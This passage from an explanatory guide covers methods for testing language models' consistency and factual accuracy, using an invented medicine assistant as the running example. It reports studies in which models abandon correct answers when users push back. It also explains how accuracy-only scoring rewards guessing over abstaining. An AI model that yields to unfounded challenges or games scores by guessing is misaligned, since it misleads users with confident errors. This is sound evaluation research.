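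Other researchers doubt that wording matters so much. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes most of the sensitivity in earlier studies to rigid grading programs that failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected form. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts was 0.28 with one such program and 0.005 with a judge model as the grader. This is a good reason to check the grader before attributing the variation to the model, but it doesn't contradict Faghih and colleagues, who also found that averages were fairly stable. An average can stay the same while answers to individual questions change in both directions.

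Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model is right on every wording of a question and how often it is right on at least one. The first figure is useful where any mistake is dangerous, but it depends on the number of wordings. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each wording correctly gets every wording right 64% of the time with two wordings, but only 33% of the time with five.

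### RoParQ

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, turned the spread across paraphrases into a single score. The benchmark contains multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and maths. Each question appears in its original wording and in two paraphrases, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choi shuffled the answer choices into eight orders so that a preference for a position, such as the first, wouldn't affect the result.

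Suppose a model picks the right answer in all eight orders for two wordings but in only four for the third. Its accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.5, and their standard deviation is about 0.24. Choi averages the standard deviations over all questions and calculates

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

An average spread of 0.24 gives a score of about 2.1. Each extra point means the average spread is half as large. Claude's score of 3.4 on general knowledge corresponds to a spread of about 9 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 2.2 corresponds to about 22.

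| Results from Choi | General knowledge: accuracy | XParaCon | Maths: accuracy | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 2.19 | 73.8% | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.2% | 3.27 | 93.4% | 3.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 2.66 | 34.4% | 2.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 2.85 | 94.2% | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 3.38 | 91.5% | 4.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.1% | 3.34 | 94.1% | 4.20 |
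| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 3.43 | 95.9% | 5.16 |

Larger models in the same family generally did better, but the choice of questions makes the ranking less reliable. Choi kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in all eight orders for just one or two of the three wordings. That model was bound to look inconsistent, and all the models would probably vary less on ordinary questions. Claude and Gemini may also have had an advantage on paraphrases they wrote themselves. Choi cites Llama's similar average accuracy on the three wordings as evidence that the paraphrases were sound, but this can't show that each paraphrase kept its meaning.

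A model that is wrong every time has no spread, so XParaCon can rise while accuracy falls. Choi trained some of the smaller models to restate a question before answering it. On maths, Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent (XParaCon rose from 1.92 to 2.32) but less accurate (from 73.8% to 68.5%). Mistral 7B became more accurate (from 34.4% to 40.5%) but less consistent (XParaCon fell from 2.73 to 2.62).

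### Changing the language

A translated question is a paraphrase in another language. The tester has to check the translation, then translate the answers back or have bilingual people group them. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that sampled repeated answers from four models, converted them into English and compared how often each answer appeared in each language. It found the models' factual answers "systematically unstable" across languages. This may be partly because models fail to match names across languages. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), models hardly ever recall a fact consistently when they fail to match the names in it.

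Simple agreement can be misleading here. Suppose both versions of the assistant judge 100 claims as true or false, in English and in Spanish.

| Invented example: 100 claims | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 60 | 45 |
| Right only in English | 20 | 15 |
| Right only in Spanish | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong in both languages | 15 | 40 |

B's verdicts agree across the two languages on 85 claims and A's on 75, but B is ahead only because it gets more claims wrong in both languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) instead measures the share of claims right in English that are still right after translation, which is 75% for both versions (60/80 for A and 45/60 for B). This measure leaves out the five claims that A got right only in Spanish, so the tester should publish all four rows. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) likewise compares methods separately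 for answers that are both right, both wrong or split, to check whether consistency has improved by more than accuracy alone would explain.

Accuracy and consistency can also respond differently to training. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method with the highest accuracy on the kind of questions used in training did not give the highest consistency. The gains from the method that improved consistency most did not carry over to answers in the model's own words.

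### Asking "Are you sure?"

Users also question answers they have already received. A tester can imitate this by replying to an answer with a challenge that contains no new information and checking whether the answer changes. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of three challenges nine times after each question. On maths problems, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, fell from 41.4% to as low as 36.4% with "Are you sure?" and from 41.0% to 29.1% with "You are wrong". Repeating the question instead changed accuracy by less than 3 points, so most of the loss came from the challenge.

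On a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose by about 2 points, from about 10%. He et al. suggest that this happened because the model switched answers at random when challenged. If each challenge makes a right answer wrong with probability a and a wrong answer right with probability b, accuracy moves towards b / (a + b), wherever it starts. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, this limit is 33%. One challenge then lowers an accuracy of 80% to 73% but raises one of 10% to 13.5%, although the model has learned nothing in either case.

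Newer models are steadier on the whole. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine models that reason before they answer. After each right answer to a multiple-choice question, they sent eight challenges in random order, including rudeness, disappointment and a claim to be an expert. GPT-5.1 kept 545 of its 578 initially correct answers through all eight challenges. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy but kept only 317 of its 664 correct answers throughout. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model, while the claim of expertise generally had the least effect.

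### Variation that is not a fault

Whether a difference between outputs is a fault depends on the request. Someone who asks twice for a birthday poem may well want two different poems. Faghih and colleagues accept variation in creative writing and summaries. If the assistant summarises a leaflet in two ways, the tester should compare the facts in the summaries and ignore their style.

Some factual questions have several right answers. McCabe and colleagues give the example "Name a continent". A model that named each of the seven equally often would have an agreement of only about 0.14 and an entropy of about 1.95, without making a mistake. The tester can avoid this by asking for all the continents, because only one list is right. Likewise, the tester should ask for all of Telvadin's side effects. Answers should also differ when the question leaves out something important. "How much can I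 take?" has one answer for an adult and may have another for a child, so the tester should state the age or accept a reply that asks for it.

Changing an answer is a fault if the user has given no reason to change it, but not if the user has supplied good evidence. Li and colleagues challenged only right answers and offered no new facts, so a model that never changed its answers would have got a perfect score. To detect such a model, the tester can also reply to wrong answers with the relevant line of the leaflet. Suppose version B changes 15 of 100 right answers when the user says "You are wrong", and corrects 90 of 100 wrong ones when the user quotes the leaflet. A model that never changed its answers would score 0 on both tests, and one that always accepted the user's objection would score 100 on both.

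## Asking logically linked questions

To find contradictions that repeating and rewording a question would miss, the tester asks questions whose answers constrain one another. For example, Version A of the invented medicine assistant might always answer "Yes" when a user asks whether six Telvadin tablets a day are safe, and also when a user asks whether six are unsafe. The two answers can't both be true. Repeating and rewording either question can't expose a model that answers "Yes" to everything, because its answers to each question are consistent.

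When two answers can't both be true, at least one is wrong. So if a model contradicts itself on 12 of 100 pairs of questions, at least 12 of its 200 answers are wrong. The tester doesn't learn which ones, and answers that are consistent with each other may also be wrong.

### Building a linked set

The tester starts with an ordinary question and uses rules of logic to derive others from it.

| Link | Invented questions | Answers that contradict each other |
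|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is it true that an adult may take six tablets in 24 hours? Is it false? | The same answer to both |
| Contrapositive | Must everyone with a stomach ulcer avoid Telvadin? Is everyone who may take Telvadin free of stomach ulcers? | Different answers |
| Consequence | May an adult take six tablets in 24 hours? May an adult take five? | Yes to six, no to five |
| And | Is Telvadin a painkiller? Should people take it with food? Are both of these true? | Yes to each part but no to the whole, or no to a part but yes to the whole |
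| Or | Can Telvadin make an ulcer bleed? Can ibuprofen? Can at least one of them? | Yes to a part but no to the whole, or no to each part but yes to the whole |

The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A", which is true in exactly the same cases. However, "if A, then B" doesn't imply "if B, then A". A model that allows six tablets should also allow five, but a model that allows five and not six hasn't contradicted itself.

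A statement's negation differs from its opposite. "Telvadin is safe for every adult" and "Telvadin is dangerous for every adult" are both false if the drug harms only people with ulcers, so a model can reject both without contradicting itself. "Or" is also ambiguous in English. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had a language model write questions joined with "or". They warned it in the instructions that "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between the two, and recommended asking whether either of the following will occur. They then used a second call to the model to reject any set whose questions lacked the intended logical relation.

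A negated question such as "Is it not correct that…?" can also encourage a model to agree with the questioner, as *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns. The paper's more neutral alternative is to begin one form of the question with "Is it true that" and the other with "Is it false that".

Negation is still difficult for recent models. To be consistent, a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has to name another city when asked for one that is not the capital. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared answers to ordinary and negated prompts for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. The six open models were more likely to repeat an answer if they had been confident in it the first time.

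### CRTBench

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of such questions called CRTBench. It has 350 families, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question gives the premises "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining", then asks whether the ground is wet. The first reformulation replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The second asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, and the third asks whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the answer. The fourth uses the passive voice ("Is the ground made wet?") as a control, changing the wording but not the logic.

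A model may answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Gu and Chen call a family consistent only if all five answers are correct.

| Results from Gu and Chen (%) | Base question right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
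| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

Each of the last three columns gives the share of families in which the model got both the base question and that column's reformulation right. A model with an independent 98.9% chance of getting each question right would get all five right about 95% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini did so only 60.3% of the time, so the reformulations must have been harder for it than the base questions. Its score for the passive voice was almost perfect, which suggests that it had trouble with the logic rather than the rewording. The evidence for this is weaker for Claude and Gemini, which did about as badly on the passive voice as on the contrapositive.

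More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal but left GPT-5.4's overall score unchanged. At high effort, GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on families with several negations but fell from 92% to 20% on the 50 families about "all" and "some" (quantifiers). It was too cautious on the quantifier families, answering "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, all of which Gu and Chen marked wrong. It answered the other 131 correctly, so it never confused "Yes" with "No".

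A model can accept "All unicorns have horns" without accepting "Some unicorns have horns" and still be consistent. In modern logic, the first doesn't entail the second, because there may be no unicorns. Questions that test the inference from "all" to "some" should therefore state that the group has at least one member.

Gu and Chen checked every family by hand but did not measure whether independent reviewers agreed with them. At least one of their negated questions is not the negation of its base question. The base question is whether an animal is "necessarily a dog", and the supposed negation is whether "we can rule out" that it is a dog. They correctly labelled the answer to both as "No".

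### Separating contradictions from errors

CRTBench counts a family of questions as consistent only if every answer is right, so its score mixes accuracy with consistency. A model that always answered "Cannot be determined" would never contradict itself, but it would score zero on every family whose right answers are "Yes" or "No". A model that treated cats as reptiles in all five questions about them would also score zero on that family.

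The tester can avoid this by counting the outcomes separately. Suppose both versions of the assistant answer 100 questions and their negations.

| Invented example: 100 pairs | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 78 | 70 |
| Both answers wrong, but they fit together | 4 | 20 |
| The answers contradict each other | 15 | 2 |
| At least one abstention | 3 | 8 |

Version B contradicts itself on 2 of the 92 pairs it answers in full (about 2%), and version A on 15 of 97 (about 15%). As in the comparison of languages, B's rate is lower largely because more of its wrong answers agree with each other.

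Abstentions can have an even greater effect. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave small open models sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them, then whether its negation did. They added the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" to the two questions and counted any excess over 1 as a contradiction. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average excess, 0.025, but it committed to an answer on only 7.4% of the 204 items. TinyLlama committed to an answer on 79.4% and contradicted itself on every item.

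Low commitment is sometimes correct. In 62 of the 204 items, the premises implied neither the conclusion nor its negation, so a model should have answered "No" to both questions. But Qwen2.5-3B abstained on more than 90% of items whether or not the premises settled the matter. Mohammad and Hasan therefore recommend reporting the share of items on which a model commits to a position alongside its contradiction rate.

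### Linking probabilities

Some answers are probabilities, such as the chance of a side effect or an election result, and these also constrain one another. Paleka and colleagues used ten such constraints to test forecasts by 2024 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They took questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generated others from news articles. All the events were settled after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also check the forecasts against what happened.

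They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 0.5 scores 0.25. In the table below, P(B given A) is the probability of B if A happens. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations of the rule tended to be less accurate.

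| Check used by Paleka and colleagues | Rule | Correlation with Brier score: market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
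| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

For a conditional check, the tester could ask version A how likely a patient is to get stomach pain from Telvadin, how likely a patient with stomach pain is to stop taking it, and how likely both are to happen. If it answers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, it has broken the rule, because the third answer should be 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

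### The arbitrage measure

Forecasts are rarely exactly consistent, so a tester needs to measure how bad a violation is. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee through arbitrage, which here means trading on inconsistent prices.

In their market, a trader who moves the price of an event from a to p earns ln(p/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of a and its negation a probability of b. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1, and chooses p so that the total profit is the same either way. That profit is

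V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For reports of 0.5 and 0.6, this is

−2 ln(√(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6)) = −2 ln(0.9949)

or about 0.010. The trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trade on the event loses 0.106 and the trade on its negation gains 0.117. If it doesn't happen, the trades gain 0.096 and lose 0.086. The profit is 0.010 in both cases, apart from rounding.

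Reports of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a total that is off by 0.1, but they cost about 0.057. The consistent prices are about 0.97 and 0.03, so the trader has to more than triple the 0.01 price. The logarithm accounts for the fact that a probability of 0.01 is a much stronger claim than one of 0.03. The three answers about stomach pain would cost about 0.020.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which allows for small variations between runs. By that standard, o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions.

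*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a different kind of bet, with fixed prices and a limited total stake. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Here, that guaranteed profit equals the smallest change that would make all the forecasts consistent, measured by the forecast that has to move furthest. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two separate ranges of a share's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The combined probability is 0.0334 higher than the sum of the other two, and moving each of the three forecasts by a third of that difference, about 0.011, makes them consistent.

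By this measure, reports of 0.5 and 0.6 are as bad as reports of 0.89 and 0.01, because each forecast must move by 0.05. It suits a tester who cares equally about errors at every probability. The logarithmic measure is better for rare side effects, where the difference between 1% and 3% matters.

### Do consistent models forecast better?

Across all ten checks, the correlation between arbitrage and the Brier score was 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. The conditional checks had the strongest correlation with the Brier score. The negation check predicted it poorly, with a positive correlation on one set of questions and a negative one on the other. One possible reason is that a model with no forecasting skill can pass the negation check by answering 0.5 to every question. Those answers also pass the paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but they fail the conditional check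 because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

These correlations come from at most 15 forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without written reasoning. Paleka and colleagues also point out that better models may simply be better at both tasks.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relation in newer models. They asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, about 14 linked events for each of 100 combinations of a share and a date. The rank correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.91. The Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, while the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models therefore differed more clearly in consistency than in accuracy on this test. The training data for some of the newer models may have included the share prices, which would affect their accuracy scores.

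The way the tester asks the questions also affects how consistent the answers are. GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt. Members of the public usually ask one question at a time, so anyone testing the medicine assistant should do the same. The prompts should also leave out irrelevant remarks, because adding "my gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the changes that increased inconsistency most.

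### The complement test

A model may give inconsistent probabilities because it handles negation badly, because any change of wording affects its answers, or because its answers vary at random. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tried to separate these causes in three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B). They studied simulations of how opinions spread. Each simulated person (an agent) sees a claim, its own earlier probability for the claim and the probabilities its neighbours report. The model then gives the agent's new probability.

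For each claim, the researchers wrote a second prompt that described the same situation using the opposite claim. In one of 24 invented worlds, for example, a token is either red or blue. If the first prompt asks about "the token is red" and gives the agent's earlier probability as 0.75, the second asks about "the token is blue" and gives 0.25. The neighbours' probabilities change in the same way, and any evidence stays the same. Neither prompt needs the word "not". The model's two answers should add up to 1.

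As a control, Imel and Qi paraphrased each claim. On average, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by two to ten times the change caused by a paraphrase, so general sensitivity to wording can't account for most of the discrepancy. Difficulty with negation doesn't fully explain it either. Explicit negation made the discrepancy larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma. Many pairs were also perfectly consistent, including 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs when the prompt contained evidence.

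To allow for random variation, the tester again repeats both prompts. The average discrepancy compares the two average answers, while the single-draw discrepancy compares individual answers and then averages the differences. Suppose the two answers should add up to 1, but the model answers each prompt with either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Both averages are 0.5, so the average discrepancy is zero. But two individual answers add up to 0.4 a quarter of the time, 1.6 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, so the single-draw discrepancy is 0.3. The single-draw discrepancy measures the inconsistency a user can expect when asking each question once.

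Imel and Qi drew 80 answers to each prompt in six of the worlds. With evidence in the prompt, Llama's average discrepancy was 0.168, compared with 0.184 for a single draw, so very little of the discrepancy came from randomness in its answers. Qwen gave the same answer to each prompt all 80 times, so averaging could not have reduced its discrepancy.

Positive and negative errors can also cancel out. If one pair of answers adds up to 1.2 and another to 0.8, the average sum is 1 although both pairs are wrong. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, Qwen's answers added up to 1.19 on average, which is 0.19 from 1, but the typical pair was off by 0.33. The tester should therefore calculate how far each pair's sum is from 1, and then average those distances.

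### Forcing answers to agree

Developers can make a model's answers consistent by adjusting them afterwards. Imel and Qi averaged each answer with the one implied by the opposite claim. If red and blue are the only options and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the second answer implies 0.5 for red. Averaging gives 0.6 for red and 0.4 for blue.

For a fixed pair of answers, this repair lowers the Brier score, averaged over the two wordings, by a quarter of the squared discrepancy, so it can't make that average worse. Here the reduction is 0.2²/4 = 0.01. If the token is red, the original answers have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, and the repaired answers each have a squared error of 0.16. But someone who had asked only about red would have been better off with the original 0.7.

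The guarantee no longer applies when the repaired answers become part of later prompts. After five rounds of the simulation, with evidence in the prompts, the repair had improved the average score over the two wordings for all three models, but it beat the better of the two original wordings only for Gemma. For Qwen and Llama, a developer who knew which wording worked better would have done well to use it without the repair.

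Paleka and colleagues tried a similar repair on GPT-4o mini in 2024. Their program generated questions related to the original one, collected the model's forecasts and replaced the original forecast with the price from the arbitrage calculation. They could repeat the process on the repaired forecasts.

| GPT-4o mini on news questions (Paleka and colleagues) | Negation violation | Conditional violation | Brier score |
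|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation repaired four times | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase repaired four times | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence repaired four times | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Repairing violations of the negation rule almost eliminated them but doubled violations of the conditional rule, which the program had not tried to fix. It also made the forecasts less accurate, while the other two repairs made them slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues concluded that enforcing consistency on some checks did not reliably improve consistency on others or make forecasts more accurate. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a single repair with all ten checks would require 49 model calls per question.

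Training has had uneven results too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast and then applied the ten checks. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 67% on the consequence check, but results on the negation check got worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. They report that this improved both consistency and accuracy, while simpler corrections did not improve both. Reading the reasoning may help because it can show which of two conflicting forecasts is better supported, whereas averaging gives both equal weight.

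For yes-or-no questions, a repair can help by reducing abstentions. If a model answers "unknown" to a statement but "false" to its negation, a program can infer that the statement is true and change the first answer to "true". *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) tested a method based on this relation with two models. Both answered more questions correctly, mainly ones on which they had previously abstained. But if the model is wrong about the negation, the same step replaces a harmless abstention with a confident error.

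Adjusting a model to pass a consistency check also makes that check less useful for testing it. If the developers of the medicine assistant adjust version B until its answers to questions and their negations are consistent, a perfect score on negation is then only weak evidence of what B knows. The tester should then compare A and B on links the developers didn't use, such as consequences and conditional probabilities.

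## Checking short answers against known facts

Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the tester next compares them with reference answers. The simplest way is to ask short questions with one right answer each, such as "How many Telvadin tablets may an adult take in 24 hours?"

### Writing the questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that each question had to have a single indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two, a city and a law firm, so question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company".

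The answer also had to stay the same over time. A character in a television series may change partners, so a question about her partner had to name the season. Every question had to be answerable by 31 December 2023, because a model has no information about events after its training data ends.

Each question writer supplied a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. They also required at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models to be wrong. This made the test hard, so GPT-4o's score of 38% doesn't mean that it gets most everyday facts wrong.

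For the invented medicine assistant, one pharmacist could write questions from the leaflets and another could answer them independently. They should record the date and version of the leaflet next to each reference answer.

### Running the model and grading the replies

To measure what a model learned in training, the tester runs it without web search or other tools. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with tools get almost every question right on a later version of SimpleQA, so a test with search would mostly measure how well they search. For the medicine assistant, the tester can add a run without tools to the test with leaflets, to see what the assistant might do when a search finds nothing.

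A grader marks each reply as right, wrong or abstained. "Please check the leaflet" counts as an abstention. If the correct number isn't six, "Six, I think, but I'm not sure" is wrong despite the hedge. Replies with several candidate answers are harder to grade. Wei and colleagues mark a reply wrong if it names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored too. Haas and colleagues tell graders to treat a list of possible answers as an abstention unless the model settles on one. The tester has to set these rules in advance because they affect the scores.

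### Choosing how to score abstentions

Suppose versions A and B are each asked 100 questions. A gets 60 right and 35 wrong and abstains on 5. B gets 50 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40.

| Invented example: scoring rule | Formula | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 60% | 50% |
| SimpleQA F-score | 2 × right / (all questions + questions attempted) | 0.615 | 0.625 |
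| Right minus wrong | right − wrong | 25 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | wrong / all replies that are not right | 87.5% | 20% |
| 75% confidence threshold | right − 3 × wrong | −45 | 20 |

Version A does better on accuracy, the two are almost level on F-score, and version B does better under the other three rules. The replies are the same each time, so which version ranks higher depends on the choice of rule.

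The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. For B, these shares are 50% and 83%. *Thomson* (2026), a recent model report that still uses this score, describes abstention under it as "neither free nor fatal".

A model can still raise its F-score by guessing. Each extra attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the formula and, if it is right, 2 to the top. A guess therefore raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For B, that threshold is about 31%. If B guessed on its 40 abstentions and got 14 right, its F-score would rise from 0.625 to 0.64, but it would also give the public 26 more wrong answers. Wei and colleagues warn of this weakness, though they describe it only for guesses with at least a 50% chance of being right.

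Two models can have nearly the same F-score but very different error rates. In tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2. Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions and answered about 16% of the whole set incorrectly, while Gemini attempted nearly all of them and answered about 69% incorrectly.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average under plain accuracy, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing can't lower the score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who use such scores to train and choose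 models end up with models that guess.

They trace the gaps that models guess about to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Under the assumptions of their theorem, a model that matches its training text well will have an error rate on such facts of at least roughly the share that appear in the text exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the expected error rate is at least about 20%. This is similar to the ecologists' estimate of unseen species, because many facts seen only once suggest that many others are missing. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but accuracy tests then penalize it for abstaining.

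Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, an attempt earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer therefore costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the cost at 75% as 2.) B has a positive score at 75% because 83% of its attempts are right. At 90% it would score −40 and A −255, so a model that refused every question would beat both. A does better than B only at thresholds below about 29%.

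In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. When the prompt gave no scoring rule, this reduced errors but also reduced accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty they tried. At zero penalty, they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

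The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the double-checking method, all four had negative scores when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points.

### Objections to a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty for an error depends on the harm it does, and that an invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. They argue that a stated threshold is fair even if the number is arbitrary, because a model can adjust to it. If no threshold is stated, a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a bold one under others. The makers of the medicine assistant can choose a threshold that reflects the danger of a wrong dose.

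OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the 2025 paper, says that even better models will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. Models with search still gain from guessing when they find nothing. But Kalai and colleagues don't consider hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be very useful.

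In practice, people who ask about medicines don't state a penalty for wrong answers. A test that states one measures whether the model can follow it, which may not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. The makers could put the threshold in the assistant's hidden instructions and test the assistant with those instructions.

The *Nature* experiment also does not show how much of today's guessing comes from leaderboards. It compares scoring rules by whether they would encourage developers to adopt one remedy, and Kalai and colleagues call it stylised. The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is convincing, but it is harder to prove that developers have behaved as the argument describes.

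A three-grade scale doesn't separate small errors from dangerous ones. Wrong answers of five tablets and fifty tablets receive the same penalty. The tester should list dangerous errors separately, whichever rule produces the main score.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by the company Artificial Analysis that penalises errors. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes those that are too easy, ambiguous or dependent on one source. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and removed a question about the exact date of the last change to a software manual.

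The models have no tools. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the replies because it agreed more closely with human graders than three other models did. It can mark a reply as partly right, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

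and runs from −100 to 100. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that are wrong, partly right or abstentions. It is therefore not the share of all replies that are wrong, which for version A would be 35% instead of 87.5%.

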